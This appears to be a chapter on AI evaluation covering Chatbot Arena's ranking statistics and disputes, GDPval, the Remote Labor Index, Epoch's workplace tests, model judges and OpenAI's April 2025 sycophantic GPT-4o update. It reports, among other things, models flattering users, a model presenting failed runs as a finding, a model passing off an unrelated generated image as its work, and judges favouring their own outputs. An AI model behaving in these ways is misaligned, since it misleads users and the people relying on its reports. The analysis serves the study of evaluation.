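The software estimates the strengths and the coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on from the same votes. Suppose it finds that an answer twice as long as the other gets a 30-point advantage. If model A's answers are usually twice as long as model B's and A wins 57% of the votes, its unadjusted lead is 50 points. Its adjusted lead is 20 points, so A would be expected to win about 53% of the votes if the answers were equally long. The software can separate the effect of length from a model's strength only because each model writes some longer and some shorter answers.

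The adjustment can remove too much. One summary of the landlord's letter may be longer because it mentions the tenant's right to object, and the tenant may prefer it for that information. The adjustment also covers only the features that the operators count, so a confident tone or a compliment to the user could still win votes.

### Publishing the best of many tests

In spring 2025 Singh and colleagues published an audit of Chatbot Arena covering 2 million votes and 243 models. Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They began asking questions in November 2024, when one of Cohere's open models seemed to appear less often than its commercial rivals. The site's operators told them that some companies were privately testing several unreleased versions of a model.

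To find out how many, they collected about 5,800 random comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They attributed 27 models on the main leaderboard to Meta and 10 to Google, plus another 16 on the image leaderboard to Meta, for a Meta total of 43. The method is approximate, because some anonymous systems whose replies gave their name as ChatGPT apparently belonged to the site's own operators, who were testing software that passes prompts to other companies' models. But a few wrong attributions would not change the overall pattern.

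The site published scores only for models that the public could use, so a company could test many versions, release the one with the highest score and not disclose the others. This biases the ranking even if the versions are identical. Suppose a company submits 50 copies of one model whose true score is 1,300. After 3,000 votes each, the copies' scores will differ by chance, with a standard error of 6.3 points. The highest will be about 1,314 on average, so releasing that copy makes the model appear about 14 points better than it is. A competitor that submits one copy gets the right score on average.

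The expected error depends on the number of copies and the number of votes:

| Identical copies tested | Points gained by luck, 1,000 votes each | Points gained by luck, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

These figures are the average highest value among that many draws from a normal distribution. Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 points for 50 copies and 3,000 votes by multiplying the standard error by √(2 ln N), which gives a slight overestimate. Arena's operators ran their own simulation, starting from real votes, and in their reply to the audit they put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The two sides therefore largely agree about the effect of testing identical copies.

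They mainly disagreed about versions that differ in quality. The operators were responding to a simulation in which testing 20 versions gained 100 points. The current text of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives about 50 points for 20 versions, although one summary in it still gives 100 points for ten. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object that the result depends almost entirely on how much the versions are assumed to differ. They also argue that choosing a version that really is better is not an error, because "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job".

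A calculation supports them on the statistics. Singh and colleagues consider 50 versions whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. After 3,000 votes each, the highest score will be about 47 points above the average version's true score. About 43 of those points are a real difference in strength, and about 4 are luck. When the versions differ a lot, the winner usually wins because voters really prefer it.

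Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the site itself. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The operators correctly replied that the intervals overlap. With intervals that wide, identical copies would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can discard the lower score benefits from such chance differences. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, a 38-point gap that is probably at least partly real.

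The operators also argue that luck disappears once a released model collects new votes. This depends on whether the site still counts the votes from private testing. If a model has 3,000 of those votes and gets 2,000 more after its release, pooling them leaves 60% of the original error. If the site counts only the new votes, the error disappears on average.

An 11-point difference means winning 52% of votes instead of 50%, which a user would hardly notice. It can still affect a model's rank when four models are within 17 points of each other. A company gains more from being able to choose which version to release. If it tests 27, it can release the one voters like best, while a laboratory that tests only one has to guess what they will prefer. The published scores may then be nearly right but still compare one company's best version with another's average one.

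### What the rules allowed

In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, published rules allowing companies to test unreleased models anonymously and receive the results privately. The operators cited these rules after Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy. Part of the criticism still holds, because the rules evidently did not make clear that companies could test several versions at once; the operators promised after the audit to state this explicitly. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories during their three months of data collection.

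The operators also denied favouring large companies. They said any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that they had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But some of Cohere's tests were part of the audit, and Singh and colleagues say Cohere had never tested privately before the audit.

Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish every private score permanently and to limit each company to a small number of versions, for example three at a time. LMArena did neither. It first introduced a "provisional" label for models from companies that had tested more than ten versions in parallel, which it would remove after 2,000 new votes. Under the current policy, any model that was tested anonymously keeps a "preliminary" label until it has "enough" new votes. The label now covers more models, but the policy gives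 no number, so outsiders can't check when it should come off. Arena has also lowered the minimum number of votes for a listing from 3,000, with exceptions, to 1,000. It says it typically collects more, but scores based on fewer votes depend more on luck.

### The Llama 4 episode

The clearest case of a misleading score had little to do with luck, because the scored model was not the one developers could download. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised the Arena score of a version named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta's published model took second place after 27 private tests, though the paper's conference abstract doesn't name Meta.

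On 8 April, Chatbot Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 comparisons involving that version and added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked only 32nd.

The operators' estimate of 11 points can't explain a fall of 30 places. Voters preferred the customised model, so more votes would have confirmed its high score. The ranking was wrong about Llama 4 because the released model gave different answers from those voters had seen.

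Arena's current rules deal with part of this. A company that wants a leaderboard score before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The rules don't stop a company from tuning a model to win votes and then releasing that same model.

### Unequal data and retired models

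Companies also learn from users' prompts, because a developer that serves its model through its own connection to the site sees every prompt the model receives. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. They estimated that 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%, and that another 41 models with full open-source licences had together received 8.9%.

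The operators objected to a claim that open models had 8.8% of the data and gave their own figure of 40.9%. Most of that disagreement is about definitions, since the audit's figures for open-weight and open-source models add up to 38.6%. The operators also confirmed that they showed the best models more often, to make the site more pleasant to use, and that large companies often had several of those models.

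The audit's most striking figures on sampling are weaker evidence, because each is a company's highest rate on any day, based on 100 to 200 collected comparisons. The audit reports that models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, against 3.3% for the startup Reka. OpenAI's figure comes from 34 of 100 comparisons on the day after the date in GPT-4.5's version name. Picking the highest of many noisy daily rates overstates a company's usual rate, just as picking the best of many scores overstates a model's performance.

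To find out whether the data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model with different shares of Arena data. They compared each with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as a model judge:

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

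Singh and colleagues don't state how these win rates count ties. They describe the gain as a relative improvement of 112%. General knowledge scores on MMLU didn't improve, so the gain was specific to Arena-style prompts. The operators replied, correctly, that the 112% figure can't be applied to the site because ArenaHard has fixed prompts and no human voters. The size of the advantage in real votes is unknown, but an advantage is plausible because prompts recur. In almost 200,000 conversations with Cohere's models, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

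The criticism of how Arena retires models is the best supported. Between 3 March and 23 April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models took part in almost no comparisons, but the operators had listed only 47 as retired. About 88% of open-weight models, 89% of open-source models and 80% of commercial models had dropped out, whether officially or not. The operators agreed to mark retired models, and Arena now keeps a public list.

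Retiring models from the site can distort scores because the prompts change over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but left the site in 2023 has a score based mostly on English prompts. Its old results also affect the scores of the models it met. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task, and removing one model halfway through changed the final order. But they gave the models extreme strengths and weaknesses. For example, one model beat another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. The simulation shows that retirement can change a ranking, but it doesn't measure how much retirement has changed Arena's.

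### Two votes out of 57,477

Even with fair sampling and no private tests, first place can depend on very few votes. Huang and colleagues tested how many votes they would have to remove to change a ranking's leader. In a public set of 57,477 older Chatbot Arena votes, two versions of GPT-4 held the top places, and removing two votes (0.003%) swapped the two models.

Checking every possible group of votes would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much the gap between two models would change without each vote. They then removed the votes with the largest estimated effect and fitted the whole Bradley–Terry model again. Because of this refit, any change they found in the order was real, though the method can miss a small group of votes that would change it.

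In the two removed votes, GPT-4-1106-preview, ranked second, had lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. An unexpected result has more effect in a Bradley–Terry fit than an expected one. If the formula gives a model a 90% chance of winning and it loses, the vote pulls its score down almost twice as hard as a loss in an even match.

The result is less alarming than it sounds, because Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes. Removing two at random would almost never change the leader. For a model with 3,000 votes, removing two surprising defeats raises its score by about half a point, so the two versions of GPT-4 must have been practically tied, as a sensible reading of their intervals would also have suggested. However, when Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis with rankings based on intervals, they found cases in which a model was alone in first place until they removed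 a small share of the votes.

They ran the same check on other rankings:

| Ranking | Votes or games removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more stable because it uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. But it also compares only six models, and the scores of its top two may have been further apart. Huang and colleagues also show that a ranking is easier to reverse when the scores are close, so we can't tell from the table whether MT-bench was more stable because of the quality of its votes or the size of the gap.

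Deliberate manipulation is a more practical worry. Min and colleagues (2025), cited by Huang and colleagues, found that a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million could change the top of the ranking. An attacker first has to recognise which anonymous model wrote an answer, which other researchers have shown is possible. The site's defences include bot detection and limits on votes from one internet address.

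### What a vote can measure

People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes them poor judges of whether a response is right. They also vote before they have acted on it. Suppose the tenant asks the site whether the rent increase is legal. One model confidently says no, while the other says that it depends on the date of the last increase and asks for it. The tenant may well prefer the first answer, and if it is wrong, the vote is never corrected.

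A vote therefore records which answer appealed more to one reader at the time. The Next Web (2026) makes the same distinction between an answer that people prefer and one that is factually correct. The two are often the same. Chiang and colleagues found that users' votes agreed well with those of experts, and a voter can easily reject an answer that ignores the question or contains code that doesn't run. Votes are most likely to mislead when both answers look competent and only one is true, which presumably happens more often as models improve. Experts with more time could check such answers, but they would cost far more than volunteers. Approval ratings can mislead companies in the same way when they are used in training or release decisions.

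The voters are also unusual, since they choose to visit a site for comparing AI models and many are software developers. Singh and colleagues mention one published set of 33,000 conversations in which dozens of prompts refer to *Star Trek* and none to Chaucer. They also note a limit of 12,000 characters per prompt, which excluded long documents. A model's score is an average over what these people asked, so a hospital or law firm can't assume that the models would rank the same on its own work. More votes from the same visitors would not fix this problem, which is similar to the one with the mixture of subjects in GPQA-Diamond.

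Even so, the votes provide something a fixed test can't, because the prompts are mostly new, they come from people who want an answer, and voters can judge tone and clarity, which have no answer key. Visitors' preferences on first reading may be close to what the developer of a general chatbot needs to know.

### A company paid by the companies it ranks

In September 2025 the operators began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the company had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. By June its revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

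Arena has also added measures other than preference, including factuality and performance as an agent. Alongside the October funding, it introduced an alignment ranking, described in *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (杨, 2026, in Chinese). The ranking is based on how often models take actions that nobody requested, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or claim to have finished a task when they haven't. These measures are closer to questions with right and wrong answers than preference votes are, so they could reveal faults that voters overlook. They also bring back the need for a test oracle, because someone or something has to decide whether the task was finished.

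Arena has a conflict of interest, as the title of TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* makes plain. Its income depends on how much AI companies test, and those companies want high positions. Arena now sells something close to the private testing that Singh and colleagues wanted to restrict. Its policy guarantees only that 20% of comparisons will be between two public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one.

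Arena responds that it is a neutral third party, and the TechCrunch piece refers to its "structural neutrality". Some of its structure supports this. Voters don't know which models they are judging, so Arena can't easily influence an individual vote. Arena has published the code that calculates its leaderboards and releases some of the votes, so outsiders can repeat the calculation on those votes. The 2025 dispute began before Arena sold evaluations, and nothing in it showed that payment had changed a rank.

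The main dispute has always been about how Arena runs the leaderboard and what it discloses, not how it calculates the scores. Arena still decides which models appear, how often they are compared, when they are removed and which adjustments apply, and it publishes only part of the data. Readers also can't see how many private versions a company tested before the one on the leaderboard. If Arena published that number and the versions' scores, anyone could estimate how much of a high score was luck. Singh and colleagues asked for this in 2025, but Arena's current policy doesn't require it.

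## GDPval: experts compare AI work with a professional's

Voters on Chatbot Arena often can't tell whether an answer is right, and most vote after a single exchange. In 2025 OpenAI asked professionals to compare an AI model's work with a human expert's on tasks from their own occupation. Each comparison took over an hour on average. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting benchmark, which is named after gross domestic product (GDP).

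### The tasks and the comparisons

GDPval covers 44 occupations, including editors, compliance officers and real estate brokers. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and have the highest total wages among the occupations in those sectors that people do mostly on a computer. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published the instructions and files for 220 of them, five for each occupation, and the paper's scores come from this public set.

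The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a customer. The model gets the customer's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web and produce an Excel file.

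Each task comes with a finished piece of work by a human expert. Another expert from the same occupation reads the request and its files, then ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, including the first expert's. The human's work is a reference, as in machine translation, but the graders rank it too, so a model that does better than the professional gets a higher score, which BLEU doesn't allow.

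For each model, the team generated three pieces of work per task and had three graders assess each one. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best of the seven models in the first results was Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Graders rated its work as better than the human's or equal to it in 47.6% of comparisons. (Patwardhan and colleagues add that models matched or beat experts in "just over half the tasks", which doesn't fit this figure.) Scores rose quickly after that:

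| Model | Reported in | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | February 2026 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

The February score is from Brand and Burnham's review for Epoch AI, and the April scores are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

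These scores count ties in the model's favour, so a model that equals a professional scores above 50%. If graders called 20% of comparisons a tie, for example, an equally good model would win 40% and lose 40%, for a score of 60%. Ties also affect comparisons between models. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties, while the standard GPT-5.2 had 50% wins and 21% ties. The gap between them is 3 points if ties count and 10 points if they don't. Brand and Burnham prefer to count ties, because on some tasks the human's work leaves little room for improvement and a tie may be the best possible result.

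Small gaps in the table may be due to chance. If all 1,980 comparisons were independent, the standard error of Claude Opus 4.1's score would be 1.1 points. But the comparisons come in groups of nine on the same task. If all nine always came out the same way, the standard error would be 3.4 points, so the true figure is somewhere in between. GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.4 by 1.9 points. Even if each model had 1,980 independent comparisons, the unpaired 95% interval for that difference would extend about 2.3 points either side and include zero.

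By July 2026 OpenAI had switched to GDPval-AA v2, a version of the test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, in the table of professional benchmarks in its *GPT‑5.6* (2026). Brand and Burnham explain that in the original GDPval-AA, a model judge compares AI models' work on the public tasks, with no human work included. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 on the newer version and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494. On the usual Elo scale, this lead means that Sol would win about 81% of comparisons with GPT-5.5, but it doesn't show how often either would beat a professional. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a later model, include no GDPval score of either kind.

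### What 71% agreement means

Patwardhan and colleagues report that human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. This sounds like the share of cases in which two graders gave the same verdict, but the appendix defines it differently. A verdict scores 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with scores H₁ and H₂,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|,

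averaged over all pairs of graders. If one grader says "tie" and the other picks a winner, they get half credit. The share of identical verdicts could therefore be anywhere from 42%, if every disagreement involved a tie, to 71%, if none did.

Some of this agreement is due to chance. If two graders gave random verdicts, preferring the model's work 40% of the time, preferring the human's 50% of the time and calling the rest ties, they would score 51% for agreement. With those proportions, an agreement of 71% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.4. The 71% is also an average over models. Graders agreed most about weak models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's, so agreement was presumably lower for the strongest ones.

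A single expert's verdict is weak evidence about one piece of work. Additional experts re-rated a sample of tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human, and GPT-5's work won in 23% of the new ratings. Adding these to GPT-5's score would be wrong because nobody re-rated its wins, some of which would presumably have changed too.

An average of many verdicts is much more reliable than a single verdict, but averaging doesn't remove a preference that the graders share. If most experts favour a polished document over a plain one with better figures, the average of 1,980 comparisons will still reflect that preference.

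### Style and formatting

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that graders may have been able to guess which piece of work was the AI's, although Epoch AI describes the graders as not knowing. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but did not change the content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs also contained stray black squares, which an experienced grader could easily have learned to recognise.

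A grader who recognises AI work may mark it down out of dislike, or may be more impressed by it than by the same work from a person. Researchers could test for this by asking graders which piece they think the AI produced, then comparing the AI's win rate among those who guessed right with its win rate among those who guessed wrong. The test would be imperfect, because obvious faults in the AI's work both reveal its source and make it lose the comparison.

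The team also tested how much a better prompt would help GPT-5. They instructed it to convert every page or slide to an image, look for text that was cut off or overlapping, and check that the files matched the request. GPT-5 went from inspecting its work this way 15% of the time to 97%. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

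Experts are right to care about this, because a slide with half its text missing is unusable. But changing the instructions to the same model produced a gain larger than several of the gaps between models in the April results. A GDPval score therefore measures a model together with its prompt and tools, which differed between companies in the first results. The team used Claude through its website, which had a new feature for creating files, and ran OpenAI's models with web search and a tool for running code.

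A single win rate also combines qualities that a buyer may want to separate. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on accuracy, such as correct calculations. Claude came first overall, but someone who needed a reliable spreadsheet and could fix its formatting might reasonably have chosen GPT-5. Brand and Burnham say too little is known about whether graders judged the work as a paying customer would or reacted to how it looked.

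### Winning and being usable

A model's work can win a comparison even if nobody could use it. For example, a grader might prefer the model's quote, which leaves out the delivery date, because the human's quote has the wrong total. A model can also lose with usable work. When the further experts re-rated GPT-5's losses, they considered about 29% bad or catastrophic and 23% better than the human's work. The rest, nearly half, were acceptable but weaker than the human's.

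Patwardhan and colleagues used win rates to estimate whether a professional would save time by trying a model first. On the public tasks, doing the work takes an expert 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's attempt takes 109. If w is the share of comparisons the model wins, not counting ties, the expected time in minutes is

model's time + 109 + (1 − w) × 404.

For GPT-5, with w at 39% and a model time of about 4 minutes, this comes to about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. For the older GPT-4o, with w at 12.5%, trying the model first takes longer than doing the task without it. The saving depends mostly on w, because the review takes more than a quarter as long as doing the task.

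This formula counts every win as usable and every loss as worthless. It also assumes that the reviewer can recognise a failed attempt. The graders could compare the model's work with a professional's finished work, but a professional who tries the model first would not have that comparison.

An average also hides rare disasters. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses as catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. That is roughly one in 55 of all its tasks. A company that used GPT-5's work without review would save about $361 per task in wages, according to the paper's estimates, but would lose money overall if the average catastrophe cost more than about $20,000. GPT-5 is now an old model and its successors may make catastrophic mistakes less often, but a rising win rate doesn't show that they do.

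The tasks are also more clearly specified than most work. Each prompt contains the full context, and the model can't ask questions. When the team cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5's results got worse. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would mean professionals delegate more tasks and spend more time checking the work, not that AI could do the whole job.

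### Two tests of acceptable work

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) also compares AI work with a person's, but it comes closer to measuring whether the work is usable, because clients had already paid for the human work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed it with the data company Scale AI from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for real clients. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animations and music, and took the freelancers 29 hours on average. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts their combined value at $144,000, an average of $600 each. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would consider an AI agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

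In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reports a score of 41.3% for that model. With 240 projects, the 95% interval for this score is about 35% to 48%, so chance can't explain the rise.

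Better tools explain some of the jump from 2.5% to 15.8%. Brand and Burnham report that agents in the original test had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work before submission. The first scores probably understated what the models could do, so the models themselves may have improved less than the jump suggests.

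GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons but in 6.3% of RLI projects. The RLI projects are longer and mostly visual, and models are worse at producing images and 3D designs than documents. RLI's evaluators also had to consider whether a client would accept the work. The gap shows that calling a model "as good as a professional" means little without describing the task, though the two scores alone can't show how much each of these differences matters.

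Epoch AI tests models against the standard it applies to its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that graders used a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for changes on every task.

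The failures included errors of judgement that a quick reader could miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow but produced a chart with too much information.

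A new test in November included the stronger Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard.

A model that meets 65% of the requirements may still produce acceptable work on very few tasks. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently, it meets all ten only about 1% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it meets all ten about 60% of the time. The share of acceptable work can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly, which may be why RLI scores were so low at first.

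Epoch's result is also limited by its small sample of 11 tasks from one research group. If the tasks were a random sample of Epoch's work, failing all 11 would still be consistent with a model being able to complete up to 24% of that work. But the sample isn't random. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that models can do tends to lower their success rate on the test.

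### Model judges

Expert grading is expensive, because 1,980 comparisons at an hour each would take about 2,000 hours for each model. OpenAI therefore trained a grader based on GPT-5. It couldn't reliably handle 12 of the 220 public tasks, for reasons such as needing internet access or having to interpret sounds other than speech. On the rest, it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, using the same half-credit definition.

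Both figures include agreement by chance, which makes the gap between them look small. With the proportions assumed earlier, chance gives 51%, so the experts did 20 points better than chance and OpenAI's grader did 15 points better. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full replacement for experts.

A bigger problem is that the agreement rate doesn't show whether a judge's errors favour one side. In an invented example, experts prefer a model's work in 500 of 1,000 comparisons. One judge reverses 85 of the wins and 85 of the losses. Another reverses 170 of the losses and none of the wins. Both agree with the experts on 83% of comparisons, but the first gives the model the correct win rate of 50%, and the second gives it 67%.

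AI judges often make errors in favour of their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They took programs that 12 models had written for 177 coding problems and asked each model to judge whether each program would pass a series of tests. Running the programs gave the correct verdicts. For each judge, they calculated the share of failed tests that it wrongly marked as passed, and divided the figure for its own programs by the average for programs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

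| Judge | Correct verdicts | Self-preference ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 1.7 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 1.0 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge but also had the largest bias. This is possible because only a twelfth of the programs were its own, so mistakes about them hardly affected its overall accuracy. A ratio of 20 can also come from fairly small error rates, for example if a judge wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own.

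A model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote the program may well misunderstand it again as a judge, and so approve its own mistake. Using a judge from another company avoids the most direct form of this, but models from different companies may share misunderstandings.

Pombal and colleagues found weaker self-preference when judges checked one requirement at a time than when they chose between two outputs, as OpenAI's grader does. They used smaller models and a test of simple instructions such as "no commas", and didn't run GPT-5 or Claude as judges of pairs. GDPval itself shows some sign of self-preference, because OpenAI's grader came closest to matching human agreement on work from other companies' models.

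A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it. Pombal and colleagues used such a vote as the reference on HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose criteria include subjective qualities such as tone. GPT-5 rated its own answers about 4 points higher than the vote did. Any bias shared by all five judges wouldn't show up in this comparison.

Model judges can also become less accurate as the models they grade improve. The Center for AI Safety built a judge for the RLI that opened both pieces of work and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted its strictness until its acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators', then used it on two new ones:

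| Models graded | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models together | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, so it may be good enough for ranking them, but it was useless for estimating how many projects an agent could complete. The percentage of projects on which the judge and people agreed might not have revealed this. If people accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects and the judge accepted 43, the two could still have agreed on up to 88% of them, while a judge that rejected every project would have agreed with people on 94%.

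One of GPT-5.5's projects shows what a judge can miss. The client asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured 3D model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on that model. The judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and operating professional software is one of the things current agents do worst.

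### Correcting a judge with human verdicts

Evaluators can correct a judge's average if people grade a random sample of the same outputs. Survey statisticians have long used this method, and a version of it in machine learning has the name prediction-powered inference. The formula is

corrected score = judge's average on all outputs + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the sample.

Suppose a judge compares 2,000 pieces of AI work with a professional's and prefers the AI's in 60% of cases. Experts grade a random 200 of these and prefer the AI's work in 50%, while the judge prefers it in 58% of the same 200. The judge overestimates the AI's score by about 8 points, so the corrected score is 52%. The correction is the same whether the error comes from self-preference, a bias towards long documents or a failure to open the files.

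The corrected score has its own standard error, which combines the uncertainty from both parts:

SE = √(variance of judge's verdicts / 2,000 + variance of the differences / 200).

If the judge and the experts disagree on 20% of the sample, this gives a standard error of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 3.5 from the 200 expert verdicts alone. The judge's verdicts add only about as much precision as 30 more expert verdicts would, because the number of expert verdicts limits how precisely the evaluator can estimate the judge's bias.

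With a poor judge, the corrected estimate can be less precise than one that ignores the judge. If the judge and the experts gave opposite verdicts on 34% of the sample, the standard error would be about 4.2 points. More advanced versions of the method avoid this by giving an unreliable judge less weight. The method saves a lot of expert time only when the judge agrees with people much more often than OpenAI's grader did.

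The human-graded sample also has to include work from each model the evaluator wants to score. The Center for AI Safety's judge was accurate on average for the four models used to adjust it, but the adjustment failed on the next two. The correction brings the score only to what the human graders would have given, so if they were too easily impressed by good formatting, the corrected score will be too high as well.

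## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: good ratings for a model that had to be withdrawn

Like experts who spend an hour comparing two reports, chatbot users who click a button after reading one answer can be too easily impressed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, after users in a trial responded well to the new version. It withdrew the update within days because the model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they needed an honest answer. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

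### How the update passed its checks

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to test abilities such as maths, coding and conversation, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran a small A/B test, in which randomly chosen groups of users get different versions of a product. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the versions. In these tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users who got the update seemed to like it.

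Expert testers also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said it felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives a different account. Three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. In both accounts, OpenAI had a warning and launched anyway because of the good results from users.

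| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update |
| 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and changes its standing instructions that night |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

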